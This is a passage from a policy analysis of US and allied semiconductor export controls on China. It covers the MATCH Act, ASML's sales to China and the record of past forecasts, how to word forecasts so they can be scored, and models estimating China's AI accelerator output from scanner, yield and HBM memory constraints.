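According to CSIS, Japan and the Netherlands have often restricted their toolmakers quietly, partly to limit Chinese retaliation. If so, public statements are a poor guide to Japanese policy. A change in Japan's export ordinance or a fall in Tokyo Electron's sales to advanced fabs would be better evidence. CSIS also believes that Trump's recent remarks about Japan have made binding commitments harder to justify to Japanese voters.

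### Chinese threats and retaliation

China's Ministry of Commerce warned in April that the act would disrupt semiconductor supply chains and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies. On April 7 the government issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws applied beyond their territory. CSIS describes another April regulation, on supply-chain security, that combines China's export controls and anti-sanctions powers in one framework.

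The Nexperia dispute shows that China will act on such threats. CSIS reports that American pressure over the affiliates rule helped lead the Dutch government to take control of Nexperia, a maker of mature chips, in 2025. China retaliated against the company, and the resulting shortages stopped production at Honda plants in Mexico. The dispute was over ownership of a company, so it does not show how China would respond to an ordinary export licence. But it gave the Dutch government a recent example of Chinese retaliation disrupting manufacturers in other countries.

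An allied government therefore risks retaliation from Washington if it allows a sale and from Beijing if it stops one. The Dutch government has kept talking to both. On November 25, the day before Sjoerdsma spoke in parliament, the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers reaffirmed the importance of a dialogue on export controls.

China also has some leverage through memory chips. CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's machines, and CSIS warns that cutting the two companies off would raise memory prices during a worldwide shortage driven by AI data centres. That gives the United States a reason to move slowly, although limiting the companies' growth is one of the sponsors' aims.

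### Refusing a new control and relaxing an old one

In these statements, Sjoerdsma, Jetten and Šefčovič all object to a new American rule, but none of them proposes relaxing an existing control. If they succeed, the Dutch licence requirements would remain in place. ASML could keep selling the NXT:1980i to mature-chip fabs, but it still could not sell them the NXT:2050i. The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act is therefore not a sign that stopped sales will resume.

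A dialogue with China on export controls might eventually loosen them, but governments also use such talks to explain rules they intend to keep. The Netherlands could resume stopped sales without changing any rule, because it could grant licences even for the scanners on the EU's common control list.

The recent easing has come from Washington, which suspended the affiliates rule. When American companies can sell to more Chinese buyers, allied companies have fewer lost American sales to replace. The easing could therefore reduce this backfill while increasing China's total supply of equipment.

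### Four branches

The table gives four paths that policy could take, with a public event that would mark each.

| Branch | Event that would mark it | Likely effect on allied sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned tightening | The Dutch or Japanese government publishes an order restricting all immersion scanners, or all tools for advanced fabs | A fall, after early buying |
| US action against allied objection | BIS ends the exemption for Dutch or Japanese equipment without that government's agreement | A fall if companies comply, with a risk of Chinese penalties |
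| No change | Congress drops the act, or the deadline passes without new allied or American rules | Sales continue under current rules |
| Relaxation | ASML discloses a new Dutch licence to ship an NXT:2050i or similar scanner to a Chinese-owned fab | Some stopped sales resume |

**Aligned tightening** could happen without a new order. Any policy with the same practical effect counts under the act, so the Dutch government could stop granting licences for the 1980i. Dutch officials might prefer this because it would attract less attention in China. Outsiders would probably notice it first in ASML's forecasts.

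**US action against allied objection** could lead allies to tighten their own controls to match, as it did after October 2023. The main difference this time is scale, since the MATCH Act could stop every immersion scanner sale to Chinese-owned fabs, while the 2023 American restriction affected two scanner models at a limited number of advanced fabs. The Dutch government would have more to lose by giving in, and ASML would have to choose between American penalties and Chinese ones.

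Nothing may change even if Trump signs the act, because the Commerce Department could judge existing allied rules sufficient or miss its deadline. If the act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

**Relaxation** of the controls has the least support in current law and official statements. The MATCH Act would make it even less likely, because an allied government that loosened its controls would risk new American ones.

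The first two branches look more likely than they did in the summer, because the act is now in a bill that Congress aims to pass this year. In either case, allied sales could rise in the first half of 2027 as Chinese fabs buy ahead of the deadline. A jump in ASML's China revenue in those months would therefore be poor evidence that any government had relaxed its rules.

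## Forecasts of equipment sales to China and how they turned out

Since mid-2024, toolmakers and analysts have predicted that Chinese equipment purchases would fall. ASML's sales in China fell only slightly in 2025, and its latest guidance implies another small fall in 2026. Most of the forecasts were too low. They concerned how much China would buy under existing or tighter rules, so a forecast that allies will resume sales that have stopped needs different evidence.

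### What forecasters have to go on

In January 2026 ASML expected China to provide about 20% of the year's revenue because Chinese customers accounted for about 20% of its backlog of accepted but unfilled orders. The backlog totaled €38.8 billion, so Chinese orders came to nearly €8 billion. None of those can have been for EUV machines, which made up €25.5 billion of the backlog, so Chinese customers had placed almost three-fifths of the orders for everything else.

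ASML has better information about its future sales than any outsider, but its forecasts can still be wrong. A customer may cancel, a government may refuse a licence, or a fab may place an urgent order after the forecast is made. ASML also has to allow for changes in the rules. In April, ASML (2026) forecast total sales of €36–40 billion and said the range could accommodate possible outcomes of the export control discussions. If no new rule arrives, sales are likely to be near the top of such a range or above it.

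ASML stopped publishing its quarterly order total in 2026, according to *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. A partial substitute is ASML's long-term contract liabilities, which are mainly customers' advance payments for future machines. These rose from €3.4 billion at the start of the year to €9.3 billion, but the total does not show how much of the money came from China.

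Industry bodies such as SEMI and the Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan (SEAJ) survey their members, which covers more suppliers than one company's guidance. A survey will still be wrong if most members expect a Chinese slump that never comes. SEMI's figure for China covers spending by every fab there, including foreign-owned ones, while SEAJ forecasts Japanese toolmakers' worldwide sales for financial years that start in April. An SEAJ forecast could therefore prove right because of strong orders from Taiwan, even if Japanese sales to China fell.

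Equity analysts estimate how much chipmakers will spend and use that to forecast machine sales. Their forecasts can be very accurate a few weeks ahead. Before ASML's results for the third quarter of 2026, analysts expected revenue of about €11.62 billion, and ASML reported €11.66 billion. But ASML had told them three months earlier to expect €11–12 billion, so their accuracy was partly due to the company's guidance. Analysts can also get the total right while being wrong about China, because an error there can be offset by an opposite error about South Korea.

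Policy analysts mostly base their forecasts on the rules and on buyers' motives, as in Allen's stockpiling argument for CSIS. That argument draws partly on the July 2024 statements by the heads of ASML and ASM, so it and those statements are not fully independent predictions of a slump.

### The record since July 2024

The table mostly follows ASML, because it makes the scanners that resumed sales to China would involve. Outcomes for 2026 are provisional and use ASML's October guidance of €44–45 billion in total sales, reported in Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

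| Date and forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, heads of ASML and ASM | Chinese chipmakers will probably buy less soon | ASML's China sales fell about 7% in 2025; China's total equipment imports rose 4% | Fall came late and was small |
| October 2024, ASML | Total 2025 sales of €30–35 billion | €32.7 billion | Almost none |
| October 2025, ASML | China sales will "decline significantly" in 2026 | About 6% below 2025 | Too low |
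| October 2025, ASML | Total 2026 sales not below 2025 | 35–38% above 2025 | Correct, but far too cautious |
| January 2026, ASML | China about 20% of €34–39 billion, or €6.8–7.8 billion | About €8.8–9.0 billion | Share right so far, amount too low |
| January 2026, ASML | Sales of machines other than EUV roughly flat in 2026 | About 25% growth expected by July | Too low |
| October 2026, ASML | Fab building will support Chinese demand in 2027 | | Open |
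| November 2026, JPMorgan | ASML's revenue 10% below projections if the MATCH Act passes | | Open, and depends on the act |

ASML (2024) forecast total 2025 sales a year ahead, and its midpoint of €32.5 billion was within 1% of the result. The company had more trouble predicting its sales to China and the boom that followed.

The executives' July 2024 statement is hard to score because it gave no amount or date. An investor who took "soon" to mean a slump within a year would have been wrong. ASML's China sales fell the next year, but only from a little over €10 billion to about €9.5 billion, and SEMI's measure of equipment spending in China barely changed.

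ASML was more specific in October 2025, when it said it expected its "China total net sales in 2026, to decline significantly" from 2024 and 2025, according to the Taipei Times. In its results video, ASML (2025) added that weaker Chinese demand would probably reduce its DUV business. Its press release forecast only that worldwide sales in 2026 would be no lower than in 2025 (ASML, 2025). A year later ASML expected them to be more than a third higher, and the decline in China looked small.

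### Why the forecasts were too low

ASML underestimated demand almost everywhere, not just in China. In January 2026 it still forecast sales of €44–60 billion for 2030. By October it expected 2026 sales to reach the bottom of that range. The main cause was AI spending, which left chipmakers short of capacity for both memory and processors.

China shared in this boom. In July, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, attributed the extra Chinese demand to logic chips, mainly for customers inside China. ASML (2026) described the Chinese market as growing in step with the rest of the world. Neither explanation involves a change in export rules.

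The low forecasts also affected production. During 2025 ASML expected much lower demand for immersion scanners, so it made what Dassen called "a bit of a slow start" on them in 2026. Demand then recovered, and ASML had to speed up again. By July it expected to ship about 130 immersion scanners during the year, roughly as many as in 2025. If ASML had foreseen the recovery, it might have shipped more, including some to China.

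Companies also have a reason to forecast cautiously, because investors usually punish a missed target more than they reward a beaten one. ASML raised its 2026 guidance in April, July and October. Cautious guidance could explain the three increases, but so could a boom that kept growing, and the record is too short to distinguish between them.

Forecasters who predicted a slump may also have expected the threat of export controls only to reduce sales, when it also leads fabs to buy early.

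Raising every forecast for 2027 to correct for these errors would be a mistake, because the errors overlap and mostly come from one boom. The MATCH Act could also cut sales abruptly, and ASML's good record of forecasting total sales in an ordinary year would not help predict that.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said continued construction of Chinese fabs should support demand in 2027 and beyond, Zhang reported. Fouquet also saw no competitive threat from Chinese lithography companies, which he thought had made modest progress and had weak motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). That fits Dassen's warning about the MATCH Act, since removing ASML from the market would motivate them.

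Supply may limit Chinese sales in 2027 as much as demand does. ASML (2026) plans to raise its immersion capacity by 30% that year, from about 130 scanners to about 170. But Fouquet expects demand to exceed planned supply in both 2027 and 2028. If ASML gives scarce machines to customers in Taiwan or South Korea first, its Chinese sales could come in below forecast even if Chinese demand does not fall.

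### A smaller share of a larger total

ASML's guidance for China is a percentage of a growing total, so a much smaller share need not mean much smaller sales.

If China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025, sales to China were €9.5 billion. A 20% share of €44–45 billion in 2026 would be €8.8–9.0 billion. China's share would fall by nearly a third, but sales to China would fall by only about 6% because total sales would grow by 36% at the midpoint.

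ASML kept the 20% figure throughout 2026 while it raised its forecast of total sales. Its implied forecast for China therefore rose each time:

| Date of guidance | Total 2026 sales | China at 20% | Change from €9.5 billion in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | €34–39 billion | €6.8–7.8 billion | −29% to −18% |
| April | €36–40 billion | €7.2–8.0 billion | −24% to −16% |
| July | €43–45 billion | €8.6–9.0 billion | −10% to −5% |
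| October | €44–45 billion | €8.8–9.0 billion | −8% to −5% |

ASML's guidance in January pointed to a significant decline in sales to China, but by October it pointed to a small decline or perhaps none. ASML says China will make up "about" 20% of total sales. If total sales are €44.5 billion, a 21.4% share would be enough to match 2025 sales to China.

#### Two ways to count the share

This comparison works only if both percentages refer to the same revenue. ASML reports some regional shares as a percentage of total sales, which include servicing and upgrades, and others as a percentage of machine sales alone.

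The 2026 guidance is based on total sales, as Dassen confirmed in July. The 29.1% for 2025 must also be a share of total sales, because Chinese customers bought about 33% of ASML's machines by value that year, or €8.1 billion of €24.5 billion. If China's total was €9.5 billion, the remaining €1.4 billion was for servicing and upgrades, which is close to the usual estimate of $1–1.5 billion.

Applying the 33% to total sales would give €10.8 billion for 2025 and imply that sales to China were falling by about 18% in 2026, three times the actual rate.

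Reporters have also applied China's share of ASML's sales to the wrong total. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, described China's 42% in the third quarter of 2025 as a share of total net sales, which were €7.5 billion. *Lithography systems*, an article on the German technology site heise online, applied it to machine sales of almost €5.6 billion. Chinese customers spent €3.2 billion on everything ASML sells if the first report is right, or €2.3 billion on machines if the second is.

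Huxiu's figures for the third quarter of 2026 probably contain the same error. It reports that China provided 23% of revenue, or about €2.7 billion, which is 23% of total sales, but the percentage probably refers to machine sales alone. CFi.CN's *ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, reports that ASML's mainland China revenue rose 109.5% from the previous quarter. A rise from 14% to 23% of machine sales would mean an increase of 109% in revenue from China, whereas the same percentages of total sales would give 105%. Chinese customers therefore probably bought about €1.9 billion of machines in the third quarter, after about €0.9 billion in the second.

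If so, ASML still needs strong sales to China late in the year to reach 20% for the year. Chinese customers would have to buy about a quarter of all the machines ASML sells in the first and fourth quarters combined, assuming servicing and upgrades in China bring in €1.4–2 billion. That is possible, since China's share has often been higher, but the outcome for 2026 won't be certain until ASML publishes its annual results.

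### The forecast that allies will "resume" sales

Most allied equipment sales to China never stopped, so this forecast is already true unless it is limited to sales that an allied government's own rules blocked. The clearest test of that narrower forecast is sales of ASML's NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i.

A shipment of one of those models to a Chinese-owned fab under a new Dutch licence would support the strict forecast. ASML's order records could show the sale earlier. Chinese orders for the two models fell to zero in 2024, so even a few new orders would be informative. No published data since then show such a shipment or a new order.

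A jump in ASML's total sales to China would not be enough to show that it was selling restricted machines there. In the third quarter of 2026, its Chinese sales rose 109.5% from the previous quarter to €1.9 billion, which was still nearly a fifth less than in the same quarter of 2025. The increase was about €1 billion, roughly the price of 12 immersion scanners. ASML sold 17 more of those worldwide than in the previous quarter, according to CFi.CN, so deliveries of permitted models could explain the whole increase.

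If analysts expected sales of the newer scanners to China to resume, they would include those sales in their models, or raise their forecasts for China and cite new licences. In the most detailed recent estimate, JPMorgan's analysts instead think the MATCH Act could leave ASML's revenue 10% lower than projected and its earnings per share about 12% lower (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). In their worst case, ASML would lose up to half its revenue from servicing immersion scanners in China, and Chinese demand for less advanced equipment would fall by about a third.

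The 10% cut is measured against projected revenue, apparently for 2028, so ASML's sales could still grow. How much the cut matters for China depends on how much ASML sells there. Pascoe writes that ASML earns around half its revenue in China, but ASML's own figure is about 20%. Losing 10% of total revenue would mean losing a fifth of ASML's Chinese business if Pascoe is right, or half of it if ASML's figure is right.

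IO+ reports that the act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's Chinese sales at risk. Investors also seem worried about Chinese competitors. Huxiu notes that a rumour in late July about progress on a Chinese DUV scanner sent shares in ASML and Applied Materials down by about 7% during the day. Neither account mentions investors counting on new licences for ASML's best immersion scanners, which would have given them some reason for optimism.

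ASML's forecast of firm demand in 2027 does not imply a resumption either, because new Chinese fabs can buy the NXT:1980i and other permitted machines. The forecast assumes that ASML can keep selling those models, which the MATCH Act would prevent.

The Dutch government's four main decisions from September 2023 to April 2025 all tightened the controls, which is another reason for doubt. Four decisions are a small sample, and a new government or a trade deal could lead to looser controls. But Congress is considering penalties for allies whose controls are looser than American ones, so a probability above about 5% that ASML will deliver one of these machines to a Chinese-owned fab in 2027 would be hard to justify.

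### How to word the forecast so that it can be scored

A forecast that "allies will resume chip equipment sales to China" could be right on one reading and wrong on another, so a usable forecast has to specify five things before the outcome is known.

| Element | Too vague | Can be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Chipmaking equipment | An ASML NXT:2050i or NXT:2100i, new or refurbished |
| Buyer | China | A Chinese-owned fab in mainland China |
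| Threshold | Significant sales | At least one complete machine |
| Date | Soon | Delivered between January 1 and December 31, 2027 |
| Source | Media reports | A public statement by ASML or the Dutch government by March 31, 2028 |

If the forecast doesn't name a product, an ordinary sale of an NXT:1980i might count, and if it doesn't name a kind of buyer, so might a scanner for Samsung's factory in China. It also has to specify whether used machines qualify, because ASML sold 17 of them in the first half of 2026.

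The right threshold for a forecast depends on its purpose. One machine is enough to show that Dutch policy has changed, but it would add little to Chinese output, so a threshold of ten or twenty would be more useful for forecasting output. Either way, machines are a better unit than euros because prices can change. Huxiu reports that ASML has agreed with its main customers to raise prices for its most important products, starting in 2027. If Chinese customers also pay more, revenue from China could rise even if the number of scanners does not.

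The date in a sales forecast should refer to delivery. A customer may order a machine more than a year before it arrives, and ASML may record the revenue in a later quarter. A forecast that a fab will "buy" a scanner in 2027 could therefore refer to the date of the order, the delivery or the recorded revenue.

The hardest part of writing such a forecast is choosing the source that will settle it. The Dutch government does not routinely announce individual licences, and ASML seldom names the Chinese fab that receives a machine, so a delivery could go unconfirmed by either before the deadline. A forecast of public confirmation is easy to score but may miss a real sale. Accepting another source as well, such as a parliamentary or congressional report based on company records, would reduce the problem. Accepting anonymous press reports would catch more sales but would also count some that never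 happened.

Forecasts of **backfill** and of ordinary sales need their own wording. A backfill forecast could be that Tokyo Electron's sales of etching machines to a fab that Lam may not supply will exceed a threshold set above what Tokyo Electron would have sold there anyway. A forecast of ordinary sales could be that ASML's annual report will show more than €9.5 billion of total sales to China in 2027. Forecasts of resumption, backfill and ordinary sales could have different outcomes in the same year. For example, ASML's sales could exceed €9.5 billion without any resumption if fabs rushed to buy permitted scanners before the MATCH Act took effect.

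The forecaster should also attach a probability, so that the forecast can be scored. One common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 5% forecast of a resumption scores 0.0025 if none occurs and 0.9025 if one does, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A single score mostly reflects luck, so Brier scores are informative only over many forecasts.

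JPMorgan's estimate applies only if the MATCH Act becomes law, so nobody should score it as wrong if Congress drops the act. If the act passes, a fair test would compare ASML's actual revenue with JPMorgan's projection of revenue without the act, which the bank would have to publish in advance. The bank would also have to say which version of the act its estimate assumes, because the versions treat servicing differently.

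## How equipment supply changes estimates of China's chip output

An extra scanner raises China's chip output only if the fab that receives it can also etch, inspect and package the extra wafers. Making more AI chips also requires enough memory to go with them. An estimate that leaves out these conditions can easily be ten times too high.

### From scanners to working chips

If a fab has enough of every other machine, its scanners set the number of wafers it can process:

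wafers per year = scanners × wafers per hour × 8,760 × share of time in use ÷ exposures per wafer

A year has 8,760 hours, but no scanner prints for all of them. It stops for maintenance and for changes of product, and it sometimes has no wafers waiting. The last term is the number of times each wafer passes through an immersion scanner, and multi-patterning increases it. The second step is

good chips = wafers × chips per wafer × yield.

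"Chips" here means dies, the pieces of silicon that a fab cuts from a wafer. A finished AI processor, or accelerator, often contains two or more dies.

A scanner that handles 275 wafers an hour and runs 60% of the time makes about 1.45 million exposures a year. That is enough for 14,500 wafers if each needs 100 immersion exposures, or 36,000 if each needs 40.

### Testing the AEI estimate

In their AEI report, Fedasiuk and Torres estimated that the 90 or so immersion scanners Chinese companies bought in 2024 could sustain "several million" wafer starts of 7-nanometre-class chips. They assumed that each machine could make up to 2.4 million wafer exposures a year, which means running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour. Ninety machines would then make 217 million exposures a year, or 130 million at a more realistic 60% use.

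The number of exposures per wafer matters more. According to their report, a 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen critical layers need two to four exposures each. At three exposures per critical layer, the total is 104. But fabs can print less demanding layers on cheaper dry machines, so the immersion scanners might have to make only about 40 of these exposures, including the 36 for the critical layers.

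| Immersion exposures per wafer | Wafers a year, 60% use | Wafers a year, 100% use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 million | 2.2 million |
| 40 | 3.3 million | 5.4 million |

"Several million" is therefore reasonable if dry machines print most of the layers, and too high otherwise. The inputs are also old. According to its notes, the report by Fedasiuk and Torres takes the printing speed from a 2015 ASML press release and the 80 steps from a 2016 trade article, published six years before SMIC sold a 7-nanometre chip. If those 80 steps already include the repeat exposures, the total is closer to 80 than 100, and 90 scanners could process about 1.6 million wafers a year.

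A larger problem is that no Chinese fab is known to process nearly this many advanced wafers. Even the lowest result in the table is 1.3 million a year, or about 108,000 a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a later SemiAnalysis report, puts SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and better chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

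Other estimates are lower still. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that China was making fewer than 20,000 such wafers and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites a UBS estimate of 30,000–50,000 a month for all chips at 28 nanometres and below, which would leave much less for 7-nanometre chips. Some of the gap may be due to the difference between capacity and actual production. But if UBS is right about capacity, SemiAnalysis's figure is too high, even though SemiAnalysis calls it conservative.

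The formula implies that, at 60% use, these lines would need 20 to 50 scanners to make 60,000 wafers a month, and 33 to 83 to reach the target of 100,000 that Nikkei reported. China has about 350, so most of the scanners it bought in 2024 must be making other chips, idle until other equipment arrives, or in storage.

### What Huawei's target requires

Huawei designs China's leading AI accelerators, the Ascend series, and SMIC makes most of the dies made in Chinese fabs. According to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. That included enough for about 600,000 910C accelerators, which have two dies each.

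Each die in a 910C measures about 665 square millimetres. About 80 whole dies fit on a round 300-millimetre wafer, though its area equals that of 106. If 30% of those 80 work, each wafer gives 24 good dies, and 1.6 million dies take about 67,000 wafers. Over a year, that is 5,600 wafers a month, which would take two to five scanners.

Huawei's newer accelerator, the Ascend 950, needs even fewer wafers because its two dies are about 400 square millimetres each. A wafer holds about 143 of these, and a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. A simple model of yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. A yield of 30% on the larger die implies a D of about 0.18, which gives a yield of 48% on the smaller one. Each wafer then has 69 good dies instead of 24, so Huawei gets nearly three times as many from the same scanners, and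 1.6 million dies take 23,000 wafers.

These yields are assumptions, and a much lower yield would greatly increase the number of wafers needed. At 10% on the larger die, the target would take 200,000 wafers a year, or nearly 17,000 a month, which is most of Nikkei's figure for the whole country. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire suspects that SMIC is struggling. The 950 has less processing power than its predecessor, the 910C, and McGuire infers that TSMC may have made most or all of the dies in Huawei's earlier accelerators. If SMIC's problem is poor yield, more scanners of the same kind would mostly give it more defective dies.

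### Memory, packaging and other tools

An AI accelerator also needs memory, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM dies stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. A packaging company then joins the parts. Whatever is scarcest decides how many accelerators come out:

accelerators = packaging yield × the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per accelerator), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator) and (packages the assembly plants can build)

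In 2025 Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC could make the dies for more than 5 million of Huawei's 910C accelerators in 2026. They expected CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000–300,000 accelerators at eight stacks each. On these estimates, HBM supply would limit Huawei's accelerator output, and making more dies would not raise it.

The research group Epoch AI (2026) also identifies HBM as the main limit, but shows how Huawei has partly worked around it. One version of the 950 uses slower memory that China can already make in quantity. Huawei also had foreign HBM left over from a stockpile of about 13 million stacks that Chinese companies built up before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

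Chinese HBM should replace some of it, but it is unclear how soon. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM, whose source had not been named. Huawei acknowledged at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

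Packaging is less of a problem for China. It has packaged chips for foreign companies for decades, and Epoch AI finds that export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond dies together. Besi, a leading maker of one such machine, earned about 27% of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter.

Making HBM requires some tools that the United States restricts. Each DRAM die needs thousands of tiny vertical holes, filled with copper, to connect it to the dies above and below. According to Epoch AI, American controls cover Lam's etchers for these holes, but no equivalent control covers Tokyo Electron's. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT can still get leading equipment for this step from Japanese suppliers.

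As long as memory limits China's AI chip output, a Japanese etcher for CXMT could therefore add more to that output than a Dutch scanner for SMIC. The etcher is also a better candidate for backfill, because Lam makes a competing machine. CXMT was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Evidence about who is equipping those lines would help a forecaster more than another count of scanners.

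### How many AI chips China makes

Estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. The most recent evidence is a shipment count by the market researcher IDC, which shows that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 86% more than a year earlier. Those figures are reported in *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a note by the investment firm AdValorem that cites Reuters. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports the corresponding market shares.

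| Estimate | Published | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, all Chinese AI chips, cited by McGuire | June 2025 | 200,000 | |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | |
| Patel and colleagues, Huawei | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 |
| McGuire, Huawei, middle and high scenarios | December 2025 | 400,000 and 800,000 | 1 million and 2 million |
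| Epoch AI, Huawei | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| IDC, Huawei, cited by AdValorem | October 2026 | Over 300,000 in first half | 572,000 in first half |

Sources probably disagree about 2025 largely because they count different chips. TSMC made about 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei in violation of export controls, and many of Huawei's 2025 accelerators contain them. An official asked how many AI chips China can make might leave these out, while SemiAnalysis includes them. Some sources also count only the 910C, while others add the older 910B, which has a single die. The choice of models doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because estimates for the 910C alone also differ. Bloomberg's sources implied about 300,000 in 2025, and SemiAnalysis counted 653,000.

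McGuire credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000–300,000 finished chips for 2025. SemiAnalysis's September report gives 805,000 for 2025 and about 300,000 for 2026, so McGuire seems to have used the 2026 figure for 2025.

By IDC's count, Huawei shipped more than 300,000 accelerators in the first half of 2025. If that is right, 200,000 is too low for Huawei's shipments that year, though it could still be right for chips made entirely in China. To reach 800,000, Huawei would have had to ship about 490,000 in the second half, which is plausible given how fast it was growing.

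For 2026, Huawei had passed SemiAnalysis's forecast by the middle of the year. That forecast assumed no smuggling, and Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading AI models. Epoch AI now estimates that half of Huawei's output for the year uses it:

| Memory source | Accelerators in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
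| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. If it only matches its first-half shipments, it will end the year at 1.14 million. Any total between those two is consistent with the evidence so far. Given Downing's report, the Chinese HBM looks like the least certain part of Epoch AI's estimate.

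IDC's figures imply that three Chinese suppliers besides Huawei (Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon) together shipped about 390,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, although shipments do not show where the dies were made. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* points out that Cambricon competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and also needs scarce HBM.

Counting accelerators also overstates China's output, because each one provides much less computing power than an American equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia in 2026 but less than 4% as much computing power. If it used only Chinese HBM, it would make about 0.5% as much. IAPS puts China's domestic production in the same range, at 1–2% of what all American companies produce. In July, *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk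 and Torres, 2026) described Huawei as "on the cusp of producing advanced AI chips by the millions". That was roughly right about the number of chips, but most of them depend on slower memory or on foreign parts that are running out.

### Revising a projection

Suppose good evidence shows 30 immersion scanners reaching Chinese fabs during 2027. This should raise an estimate of China's chip output by only a small fraction of the 430,000 wafers a year found by multiplying 30 by one scanner's output. At 24 good dies per wafer, that many wafers would supply dies for more than 4 million accelerators. The corrections below use invented numbers, but each applies to any real case.

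| Correction | Scanners left |
|---|---|
| Reported deliveries | 30 |
| Remove the 20 that the projection already assumed | 10 |
| Multiply by a 90% chance that the report is right | 9 |
| Count only the 60% of 2028 output they can contribute | 5.4 |
| Count only the half that make advanced logic chips | 2.7 |

SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to grow from 60,000 to 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, and its forecast presumably already assumes that SMIC will keep importing equipment. Proof that ASML is still selling the NXT:1980i would therefore not be a reason to raise that forecast. Old shipments that come to light years later are not a reason to raise estimates of current output either. The implanters that Applied Materials illegally sent to SMIC in 2021 and 2022 help explain how SMIC reached its present output, so adding them to an estimate of that output would count them twice.

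The probability assigned to a reported equipment delivery should depend on the strength of the evidence. Company records might justify 90%, while an anonymous press report might justify 20%. The evidence should also cover the number of machines, because a court may find that one scanner arrived without establishing whether there were 30.

New equipment adds to chip output only after a delay. A machine might take six months to install and qualify, and Epoch AI allows another five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. At that pace, scanners that arrive evenly through 2027 would add almost nothing to accelerator output that year. In 2028, they would add about 60% of what they could in a full year of production.

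Many Chinese buyers of chipmaking equipment make mature chips or memory. The share of machines used for advanced logic is often the hardest number to find, because a fab can change what it makes after the machines arrive.

The remaining 2.7 scanners could process about 39,000 wafers at 100 exposures per wafer. With 24 good dies per wafer, two dies per accelerator and a packaging yield of 80%, that is enough for 375,000 accelerators. If Huawei has no memory for them, the channel does not increase its accelerator output.

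It is also safer to estimate output with and without the extra scanners, applying the memory limit in each case, before weighting the two results by probability. Suppose Huawei has spare memory for 100,000 more accelerators, and the only evidence for the scanners is an anonymous report with a 20% chance of being true. If the report is true, the scanners could supply about 416,000 accelerators, but memory would hold the increase to 100,000. The expected gain is therefore 20% of 100,000, or 20,000. A forecaster who took 20% of 416,000 first would get about 83,000, which is below the memory limit but about four times the correct figure.

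### Four cases

The next table applies the model to four policies, with results for the end of 2028. Each case starts with @lithos_graphein's estimate of 350 scanners at the end of 2026. Under the status quo, Chinese fabs import 95 a year, as in 2025, and scanners imported in the last six months are not yet running. Without servicing, the fleet loses capacity at an invented rate of 15% a year. If sales of the NXT:2050i and similar models resume, they replace some purchases of older models, and their better overlay is assumed to raise the number of good dies per wafer by 10%.

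The estimates in this section assume that advanced wafer output rises and falls with the equipment fleet, and that a third of it goes to AI dies, the largest share that SemiAnalysis's baseline gives Ascend in 2026. They also assume an 80% packaging yield and four 400-square-millimetre dies per accelerator. That is twice as many dies as the Ascend 950 uses, because Huawei plans to double performance on the same process and will need more silicon to do it.

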